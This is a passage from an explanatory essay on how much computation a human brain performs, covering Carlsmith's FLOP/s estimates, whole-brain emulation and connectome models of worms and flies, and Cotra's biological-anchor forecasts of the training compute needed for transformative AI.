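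In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), including Seth and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, try to make progress without choosing a theory. They distinguish five levels at which consciousness might depend on a system's organisation: its behaviour, its computations, its physical causal structure, the workings of a whole organism, and an organism's relations with its environment. A user of their method estimates how likely each level is to be the one that matters, then judges how far a given system has the right features at that level. The overall probability that the system is conscious is the average of these judgements, weighted by the likelihood assigned to each level.

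Some invented numbers show how this works with just two of the levels. Suppose a language model has a 0.6 chance of being conscious if computation is what matters, and a 0.01 chance if it takes an organism. Someone who thinks these two levels equally likely to be the right one gets

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.305

while someone who gives the organism nine chances in ten gets

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.069

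without disagreeing about a single fact concerning the model. In Chandaria and colleagues' own examples, the results for current language models ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They warn that this isn't an estimate of the real probability. It shows how much the answer depends on assumptions that no experiment has yet tested.

No such calculation uses the number of operations per second as an input. Integrated information theory would treat two computers that perform the same number of operations per second quite differently if only one had physical loops in its circuits. The number also doesn't measure what matters to Seth and to Milinkovic and Aru, such as how the machine maintains itself or how its energy supply relates to its computing. Even computational functionalism requires the right computation, not a large amount of it. *Does neural computation feel like something?* observes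 that brains use computation to locate sounds and judge depth, and it remains unclear why some of the brain's computing is conscious while much of it is not. The atom-by-atom model of a thermostat's strip would need vastly more computing than Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest figure for imitating a brain, but no computational functionalist would expect the model to feel cold.

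## How many operations per second would match a human brain?

From the number of operations per second a machine performs, we may be able to judge whether it is powerful enough to do a brain's work, but not whether it feels anything. Carlsmith estimates how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to do the brain's part in any cognitive task, given the right software and leaving consciousness aside. He doesn't call this number "equivalent" to a brain, because the number needed also depends on other requirements, such as how closely the machine's workings must resemble a brain's or how easily engineers must be able to find the program.

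Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, who often disagreed with one another. The project grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic. Carlsmith tried four starting points: the brain's mechanisms, parts of the brain whose work computers can already do, the brain's energy supply, and the amount of communication between its cells.

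### Counting spikes

A process inside a brain cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals that the cell sends out. A program that reproduced those signals could therefore ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. On this approach, Chirimuuta's worry about chemistry becomes a question of how many operations a program needs to reproduce the signals.

Carlsmith starts with the signals that cross synapses:

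FLOP/s = synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × operations per spike

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The high total is 10,000 times the low one. The number of synapses and the firing rate each account for a factor of 10. The remaining factor of 100 comes from the operations per spike, the only one of the three quantities that nobody can measure by looking at a brain.

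Neurons fire less often on average than some older estimates assumed, which was about 100 times a second. Single neurons can exceed that rate in bursts, but spikes use too much energy for the average to be so high. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 a second would take more than the whole body does. He estimated an average of 0.16 spikes a second in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Recordings tend to give higher rates, partly because electrodes are more likely to pick up active cells than silent ones.

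The case for one operation per spike is that a spike raises or lowers the next cell's voltage by roughly the weight of the synapse, which a program can model by adding the weight to a running total. The addition needn't be very precise. Estimates of the information in a synapse's weight range from a quarter of a bit to about five bits, so an 8-bit number would be more than enough.

More operations may be needed because a spike's effect rises and fades over several milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations for following this, and at least 10 more for learning. Carlsmith uses 100 to leave room for other complications. That should also cover several theories of how synapses learn. Gradient descent, for example, the standard way to train an artificial neural network, roughly doubles the computation needed to run it, because the computer has to work through the network backwards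 as well as forwards. But nobody knows how brains learn. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that a brain might adjust its ion channels, the tiny gates in cell membranes, as well as its synapses. There are far more channels than synapses, so reproducing this kind of learning could take much more computation.

All these figures also assume that a program does nothing at a synapse until a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse every millisecond. At one operation per update, that takes between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as updating synapses only when spikes arrive. Carlsmith treats the wasted updates as an engineering problem. That seems right if nothing important happens at a synapse between spikes, but it would be wrong if slow chemical changes there needed constant updating.

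### How complicated is one neuron?

A program also has to work out when each neuron fires. Neuroscientists' models of this vary enormously in detail. For each model, Carlsmith multiplies the operations per second needed for one neuron by 10¹¹, roughly the number of neurons in the brain.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s for one neuron | FLOP/s for a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Unit in an artificial neural network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
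| Izhikevich model | 13,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 1.2 million | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network that imitates a cortical neuron | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Detailed model of the cell and its branches (very rough) | 10¹³ | 10²⁴ |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes the flow of charged atoms through the membrane, but treats the cell as a single compartment with no branches. Eugene Izhikevich's model produces the same spike patterns with two simpler equations. Carlsmith thinks that even the Hodgkin–Huxley model has more detail than the brain's tasks require, and that many computational neuroscientists would agree.

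Some evidence supports this. According to one review, simple models predicted between 60 and 82 per cent of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells, the most common type of neuron in the cortex. But the experimenters used slices of tissue in a dish and injected current directly into the cell body. This bypasses the dendrites, which are the main source of uncertainty.

Dendrites don't just carry signals to the cell body. They have channels of their own and can produce their own spikes, and one set of recordings from living animals found between five and ten times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell body. Amodei argued that dendrites still can't add much to the cost, because of their shape. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. If it simply adds them and then applies one rule to decide whether the total is high enough, that takes 1,000 additions and perhaps 10 operations for the rule,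 or 1,010 in all. Now suppose the inputs arrive on ten branches. Each branch adds 100 inputs and applies a rule of its own, and the cell body adds the ten results and applies a final rule. The total is

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120

which is only 11 per cent more. A tree can't have more branching points than it has inputs, so even the most elaborate tree would multiply the cost by about 11.

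Carlsmith acknowledges a gap in the argument. It compares two neurons that add up all their inputs at every step, whereas his estimate counts only the inputs that receive a spike. If 1,000 synapses each receive one spike a second, the neuron receives an average of one spike, and so performs one addition, per millisecond. If it had 100 branches that each needed a new calculation every millisecond, it could easily require 100 times as much computation.

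The most striking evidence that simulating a neuron takes a lot of compute comes from a 2020 preprint by David Beniaguev and colleagues. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from a deep layer of the cortex, then trained artificial neural networks to predict its output to the millisecond. Small networks failed, but a network of seven layers, each with 128 channels, succeeded and accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the cell's voltage.

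Almost all of this complexity came from NMDA receptors, one kind of receptor at the synapses. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed their effect from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. By Carlsmith's count, the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of the cell's activity. That is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron, or about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons.

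This doesn't show that brains need 10²¹ FLOP/s. Beniaguev and colleagues said that a smaller network might work. They were also imitating a model of a neuron rather than a real one, and a brain may not depend on getting every spike right to the millisecond. Even if predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, that doesn't mean the hurricane can do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing whether a neuron's complexity is useful by trying to teach a single living neuron a task such a network can do, like recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned, that would be very strong evidence that simple models leave out too much. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, doubted that it would learn.

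### Slow chemicals, glia and electrical synapses

Brains have other ways of signalling that most models ignore. These could be essential to thinking and still take very little computing to reproduce, because a signal can have a large effect while carrying little information.

Some of the brain's chemical signals can change how an entire circuit behaves, but a program would seldom have to update them. Neuropeptides, for example, are large molecules that drift through the space between cells and act on groups of neurons over seconds or minutes. In one part of the brain, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of them. Nitric oxide, Cao's example, is a bigger obstacle for a chip that has to replace a living neuron than for a program that simulates the whole brain, because the chip must detect the gas, while the program only has to calculate its effects. That takes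 little computation unless the concentration matters at every point in space.

Glia, the brain's other cells, may also do some of the brain's computing. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes track whether the fish's efforts are succeeding, and eventually make it give up if they aren't. But glia are only about as numerous as neurons, so they would at most double the total if each took as much compute to model as a neuron. They probably take less, because one study estimated that a glial cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron, and it would be odd for neurons to use most of the energy if glia did most of the computing.

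Carlsmith is less sure about electrical synapses, which let current pass directly from one cell to another. A program might have to update them every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives. If ordinary synapses need an update only once a second, electrical ones would take up most of the operations unless they were at least 1,000 times rarer. He guesses they don't add much, mainly because neuroscientists don't treat them as central. He admits this is weak support, since researchers may neglect a mechanism because they lack the tools to study it.

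### Could the count be much too high?

A V100, a graphics chip widely used for AI around 2020, performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ clock cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might count one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That estimate is 200,000 times too high because one multiplication takes a great many transistors.

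Programmers who simulated the 6502, the chip that Jonas and Kording studied, found a similar gap. Their simulation modeled each transistor and ran at a thousandth of the chip's speed, even on a far more powerful computer.

The brain may use many neurons to carry out a single computation, roughly as a chip uses many transistors to multiply two numbers. Recordings from living brains suggest that about ten numbers can often summarise the activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons. This may be partly because single neurons are unreliable, so the brain uses many of them to represent the same thing, which a digital computer wouldn't need to do. On the whole, Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower estimate more convincing than those for a higher one. But we can replace a chip's transistors with a multiplication only because we know what the transistors are for. We don't know this for most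 brain circuits, so we can't yet calculate how many fewer operations a computer would need if it didn't simulate each neuron.

### From the eye to the whole brain

The second approach is to take a part of the brain whose job we understand, find out how much computing a machine needs to do the same job, and scale up to the whole brain. This avoids the question of which details matter.

Hans Moravec used the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, and Moravec assumed that each one reports whether there is an edge or some movement in its own small patch of the scene. His work on robot vision suggested that detecting an edge or a movement takes about 100 calculations. People can tell about ten separate images apart in a second, so the retina needs

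1,000,000 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 times a second = 10⁹ calculations per second

He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

Both steps are open to question. The retina does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating where a moving object will be, signalling that an expected flash hasn't come, and adjusting to different levels of light. There is also no agreed way to scale up from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec puts the retina's weight at 0.02 grams, while Sarpeshkar puts it at 0.4. Carlsmith gets a scaling factor as low as 1,000 by comparing neuron counts and as high as a million by comparing synapse counts.

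More recent estimates come from neural networks that predict the spikes leaving the retina. One, trained on salamander cells, needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s per nerve fibre if 2,500 cells share most of the network. Another, trained on primate cells, needs about 10⁸.

| Estimate | Retina | Brain, if 1,000 times the retina | Brain, if a million times the retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10⁹ | 10¹² | 10¹⁵ |
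| Network for salamander cells | 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁹ |
| Network for primate cells | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁰ |

The functions Moravec left out are unlikely to multiply the compute the retina needs by 10,000, let alone 100,000. More likely, the networks are inefficient. The salamander network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s on a black-and-white patch 50 pixels wide. A network that identifies objects in colour pictures 224 pixels wide needs only half as much to process ten pictures a second, and it presumably has to find edges along the way. Predicting every spike may also be harder than doing the visual processing the spikes are for. Carlsmith therefore considers the high figures only weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is too low. But the rest of the brain could be more complicated than the retina, which learns less and sends signals mostly in one direction.

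Carlsmith tries the same approach with the network that names objects, comparing it with the visual cortex. He has to guess what share of the visual cortex is used to name objects, and how much bigger the network would have to be to do it as well as a person. Middling guesses of 1 per cent and 100 times give between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain. He compares the first guess to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It is doubtful whether that guess makes sense, because the same cells also respond to movement, expectation and where the animal thinks it is.

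### What can a brain do on 20 watts?

The third approach tries to use physics to set an upper limit on the brain's operations per second. Some physical limits are too high to be useful. For example, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could in theory perform 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, but its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion.

Landauer's principle gives a much lower limit, because it concerns the energy needed to erase information. Suppose a computer adds 5 and 7 and keeps only the answer. Nobody can tell from the 12 whether the inputs were 5 and 7 or 4 and 8, so the computer has erased something. Erasing leaves the memory with fewer states it might be in. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the disorder of the computer and its surroundings to fall overall, so the surroundings must take up some heat. The minimum for one bit is

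energy = *k* × *T* × ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

In 2016, Anders Sandberg published a higher ceiling of 1.6 × 10²² operations per second. He also started from 20 watts, but he gave the minimum energy as 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. He probably used the base-10 logarithm of 2, which is 0.301, instead of the natural logarithm, since the formula then gives his figure. Correcting this lowers his ceiling by a factor of 2.3, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

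An ordinary computer erases several bits in each arithmetic operation. If each operation on 8-bit numbers erases about eight bits, an ideal computer running on a brain's energy could manage about 10²¹ FLOP/s. This may not be enough to match a brain, because computing doesn't always require erasing. For example, finding the prime factors of 15 erases nothing in principle, since multiplying 3 by 5 gives back 15. The same is true for a number hundreds of digits long, but factoring it takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. A brain that erased few bits as it computed could therefore do work that would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s to match.

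Most of the experts Carlsmith asked thought the brain was very unlikely to compute this way. The computer scientist Michael Frank was less sure, and thought some of its processes might come close. Measurements of real cells suggest otherwise. A 1998 study estimated that synapses and neurons use between 10⁵ and 10⁸ times the minimum energy needed for the information they handle. If the whole brain were that inefficient, it would erase only about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits a second.

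### Is 10¹⁵ enough?

The fourth approach measures communication instead of arithmetic. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated how often signals pass between the brain's cells, then looked at how much arithmetic a few existing computers do for each message they pass. If a brain had the same ratio, it would perform between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. There is no obvious reason why it should have that ratio, and Carlsmith didn't check the estimate in detail.

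He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is required at less than 10 per cent. These are personal judgements rather than the output of a formula, and he says that the science is far from settled. A single program that matched the brain's performance at a given number of FLOP/s would show that the number is enough, but showing that it is necessary would mean ruling out every program that uses less compute.

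In 2020, ten V100 chips cost about $100,000 and could together perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Nobody could make them think like a person then, and if Carlsmith is right, that was mostly because nobody had written the program to do it.

His figure is for matching what people can do. Whole-brain emulation has the harder aim of modelling a particular brain on a computer in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for emulation depend almost entirely on the level of detail.

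| What the model follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Activity of whole populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| The chemicals involved in each cell's metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| States of groups of proteins | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The last three figures are higher than the number of bits a brain could erase in a second. This isn't a contradiction, because a brain doesn't have to calculate what its molecules will do, any more than a thermostat's metal strip has to calculate how far to bend.

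In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants thought the level of detail needed to emulate a brain lay somewhere between individual spikes and metabolism. Estimates of the operations per second required differ by a factor of ten million across that range, and Carlsmith warns that the participants were not a random sample.

### Worms and flies

The most direct way to find out which details matter is to leave some out of a model and see whether it still behaves like the animal. This requires a very small animal, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of the connections between these neurons, called a connectome, since 1986. Even with a Hodgkin–Huxley model for every neuron, a simulation would need less than 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, which a phone can supply.

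Yet in 2020 no simulated worm behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on OpenWorm, a project to build one, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. Researchers lacked information about the worm rather than computing power. A map of connections shows which cells touch, but not how strongly each one affects the next or how those effects change. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) notes that researchers have since built models in which a worm's brain, body and surroundings interact.

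Work on the fruit fly has moved faster. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes two early models, from 2019 and 2022, that covered only about 15 per cent of the fly's neurons. Their builders had no complete connectome, so they guessed many of the connections from how close the cells were to each other. One team used very simple neurons and the other used Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, but neither model predicted the activity of particular cells well. The extra detail in the Hodgkin–Huxley neurons evidently didn't make up for not knowing the wiring.

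A complete connectome of an adult fly's brain appeared in 2024. That year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model with very simple neurons, using only the connections and the type of chemical each neuron releases. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the resulting activity correctly predicted neurons that a real fly uses to start feeding. For this reflex, at least, the model could make correct predictions without simulating each neuron in detail.

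Several groups have now connected such models to simulated bodies. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* builds the connectome into the program that controls a virtual fly, and reports that the program can control whole-body movement. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) uses a newer map that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and reports behaviour without any training. Training may enable a network to walk well whatever its wiring, so behaviour without training is better evidence of what the wiring itself can do.

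The results so far seem uneven. *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that reflexes survive when engineered actuators move the body, but that coordination needs stand-ins. The simple neurons could be leaving out something that coordination depends on, or the fault could lie in the simulated body, since walking depends partly on the shape of the legs.

It can also succeed for the wrong reason. *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 paper that *The cyborg fly* cites, asks whether a worm's brain could control a fly's body. If enough training could make that work, a virtual fly that walks would be poor evidence that anyone had accurately modelled a fly's brain. Better evidence would come from predictions about particular neurons, like those Shiu and colleagues tested, and from behaviour the model wasn't trained or tuned to produce.

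A fly's brain is small enough for researchers to compare levels of detail without running out of computing, though they can also learn little from a fly that walks and feeds about the details needed for planning a journey or learning a language. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on one chip with rearrangeable circuits. Simulating these neurons with Izhikevich's model would take about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. Even if each neuron needed a network as large as the one Beniaguev and colleagues trained, the total would be about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of what the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do in 2020.

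## How much computing does it take to train a mind?

Carlsmith's estimate is for running a system that matches a brain. The cost of training one also depends on how long it has to practise:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of practice × seconds of practice

Suppose two systems each use 10¹⁵ FLOP/s during training. One needs a year and the other needs 1,000 years, so their training takes about 3 × 10²² and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Once trained, both need the same computing power to run.

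In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) of Open Philanthropy tried to estimate from biology how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020. She meant a single model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This target differs from matching a person at every cognitive task, though she expected that such a model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do.

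A biological anchor is a quantity from biology used to guess how much compute training needs. Cotra used six.

### A billion seconds

The simplest is the lifetime anchor, which counts the computing a person's brain does while growing up. Cotra allowed a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for an infant to become an adult at the peak of their productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This figure is only about ten times the compute DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its 2019 program for playing the computer game StarCraft. Cotra thought the figure was much too low and raised it a thousandfold, to 10²⁷.

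One of Cotra's reasons was that machines need far more practice than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, or roughly 100 lifetimes of 32 years. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. Cotra also drew on Paul Christiano's brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human versions typically used energy 10 to 1,000 times less efficiently, but were 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in manufacturing cost. Training a system seemed to her more like manufacturing a technology than running one.

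She also argued that, since AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, some company would probably have built a transformative model already if ten times as much compute were enough. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and treated values up to 10²⁷ as less likely, which moved the median of the lifetime anchor to about 10²⁸.

### What a newborn already has

The estimate of 10²⁴ counts computation only from birth, which treats a newborn's brain as a network with random connections. But babies may be born with some grasp of what faces look like, how languages are put together, and how physical objects behave. A machine without this knowledge has to learn it in training, unless researchers find a way to build it in.

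Much of what a newborn inherits must consist of rules for growing a brain that learns well, because the genome is too small to hold a complete wiring diagram. The human genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits and the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, which leaves at most one bit for every 16,000 synapses. Such rules can be short and still take an enormous amount of computing to find. A six-digit code takes a few seconds to write down, but someone who doesn't know it may have to try a million combinations.

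*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes a simulation of this kind of inheritance. Each artificial network starts with connection strengths from its parents and then learns from experience. Selection favours the networks that perform best after learning, but they pass on only the strengths they started with. The evolved networks learned significantly faster. They seem to have inherited a readiness to learn the task rather than the ability to do it. A reviewer at the journal *eLife* pointed out that it would be more realistic to evolve the networks on a range of tasks and then see how they learned a particular one. A human baby has to be ready to learn things its ancestors never encountered, such as reading.

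The lifetime anchor is therefore closer to the computing needed to educate a brain than to produce one from scratch. Cotra's much larger evolution anchor is an estimate of the computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

### From a brain-sized network to a training bill

Cotra put most weight on three neural-network anchors, which take only the brain's size from biology and use experience with artificial networks for the rest. They share a formula:

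training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

*F* is the number of operations the system performs in a "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much information as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is about three or four words. *H* is the effective horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the system better or worse. *F* × *H* is the compute needed for one data point, or useful piece of practice. The number of data points needed is *KP*^α, where *P* is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and *K* and α are constants estimated from existing networks. With *K* = 1,700 and α = 0.8, a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points.

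Cotra tried this out on a system that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She guessed that its network would have to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ operations per subjective second. Playing a new game well takes a person several hours, so she set the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds:

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

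(Her printed calculation uses 10¹¹ parameters, but her answer follows only from 3 × 10⁹.) That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, which she thought was why nobody had done it.

For a transformative model, she took *F* to be about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she assumed that human designs are less efficient than evolved ones. She estimated the number of parameters from how often existing networks use each one. They perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter for each input, and a system working at human speed would need to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. She settled on about 30 operations per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, a little below her figure for the number of synapses in a brain.

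The formula then requires about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or two per parameter. If a data point lasts 32 seconds, training takes about 2 × 10³² FLOP, and if it lasts a year, the total is a million times higher. Cotra used ranges instead of single values and got somewhat lower medians.

### How soon can you tell if it worked?

Horizon length was Cotra's biggest uncertainty, because she considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A language model's prediction of the next word can be checked immediately, but a manager who changes how a company hires people may have to wait years to learn whether the change worked.

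Cotra's argument for long horizons begins with the fact that gradient descent needs vastly more examples than a person does. She doubted that researchers could soon write a learning method as efficient as a human's. The alternative is meta-learning, in which training produces a system with its own, better way of learning. GPT-3 could already pick up some tasks from a few examples in a prompt, but she thought these were mostly tasks that wouldn't require a person to learn anything new. People probably got their ability to learn from natural selection, which depended on how well animals did over months or years. It might take as long to tell which of two similar AI systems learns better.

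There are also good reasons to expect shorter horizons. A person could reward a machine straight away for actions likely to have good results later, much as small children brush their teeth to please parents who know about tooth decay. A long piece of reasoning may consist of short steps that a system can practise separately. And the parts of a task that take longest to judge may be simple to learn.

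Cotra illustrates the last point with an imaginary robot that has many complicated joints and gets a reward for walking left for 10,000 steps. Learning to walk is hard, but the robot can judge each movement within one step. Learning to go left takes 10,000 steps to judge but is very easy. If we suppose that walking takes a million data points and direction takes ten, the average horizon is

(1,000,000 × 1 + 10 × 10,000) / 1,000,010 ≈ 1.1 steps

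This works only if the long episodes are rare. If 1 per cent of the data had to be year-long episodes, the average length would still be more than three and a half days.

Long horizons would also make it hard to find enough suitable experience to train on, a limit the formula leaves out. If eight billion people each contributed one year-long episode every year, they would take about 80,000 years to provide 6.5 × 10¹⁴ episodes. Cotra therefore imagined simulated worlds, run much faster than real time, in which copies of the system compete and cooperate.

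### A mind's worth of bytes

The genome anchor uses the same formula but replaces the number of parameters with the number of bytes in the human genome, 7.5 × 10⁸. The idea is that evolution searched through genomes, which are far smaller than brains, rather than through all possible brains, and each genome then grew a brain. Cotra combined this with horizons of one to 32 years, since natural selection works on whole lives. Her median estimate was 3 × 10³³ FLOP, about 30,000 times less than for a brain-sized network with long horizons.

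She doubted that researchers could build such a system soon, because each parameter would have to control millions of operations a second and nobody knows how a genome does this. She found it more plausible that the genome's size indicates how much a system must learn from long experience, and that the system learns the rest from short lessons. Even so, the anchor implied that training a machine to learn new video games as quickly as a person should have cost only a few million dollars. Nobody had produced such a machine by 2020, despite various attempts.

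The table gives the medians and weights from Cotra's own report. Later summaries don't always match it. In its 2022 guide to the report, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave a weight of 15 per cent to the short horizon and 20 per cent to the long one.

| Anchor | Basis for the guess | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
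| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, data points of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, data points of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, data points of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computing by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
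| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The highest median is 10¹³ times the lowest. The weights are Cotra's personal judgements, and she said others could reasonably choose different ones. She then estimated how fast spending on training would grow, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computing needed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031, a 50 per cent chance by 2052 and an almost 80 per cent chance by 2100.

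### Past a lifetime's computing

Training runs passed the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP within two years of Cotra's report.

| Training run | Year | Estimated FLOP | Multiple of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 10²³ | 0.1 |
| Google's PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Largest published estimate | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

Companies with closed models usually keep the numbers secret, so the later figures are outsiders' estimates. There don't seem to be comparable public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026.

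Uncertainty about how much the brain computes doesn't change the comparison much. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s puts a lifetime's computing between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest training runs have passed the upper end. They would fall short only if the brain did far more computing than he thinks likely, such as 10²¹ FLOP/s, which would bring a lifetime's total to 10³⁰ FLOP.

A machine can use more computation than a person's brain does in 32 years and still learn quite differently from a person. It reads far more text than anyone could, and it usually stops learning once training ends. Inheritance may explain part of the difference, since the machine starts with almost none of what evolution gives a baby. People may also have a better method of learning. The two explanations are hard to separate because people inherit that method too.

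The total also doesn't show how a system uses its computation. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, but its training took less than 10²⁴ FLOP because it did so little computing for each word. A brain does much more computing for each second of experience, but has far less experience to learn from. Two systems could use the same number of operations in training even if one had much less data and did more computing on each piece of it, and there is no reason to expect them to learn the same things.

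### Ten times a year

In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander compared Cotra's assumptions with what had happened since. His Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. If a company has twice as many chips and its programs need half as many operations to reach the same result, its effective compute has grown fourfold.

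Cotra's assumptions, and those of a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6 times a year. Epoch AI's data showed growth of 10.7 times a year. Physical computing alone grew 3.6 times a year, and better algorithms multiplied that by about three. Cotra was fairly close on spending and the price of computing. Her biggest mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, when they improved by about 200 per cent.

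Cotra had relied mainly on a single study of programs that recognise images. In that study, a 2019 program needed about 44 times less training compute than a 2012 program to reach the same accuracy, so the amount needed halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 per cent a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly measure whether they are getting closer to one as they can with a standard image test. Alexander thinks the study was misleading because algorithms improve faster on hard, new problems than on ones where people have already found the easy improvements. Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on this part of her forecast.

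Small differences in annual growth become very large over time. Suppose effective compute starts at 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and has to reach 3 × 10³⁴, the median for medium horizons. That takes about 21 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and about 11 if it grows 10.7-fold. This calculation leaves out the slowdown in spending that Cotra expected, but it shows why faster progress in algorithms matters so much. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the predicted date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2030.

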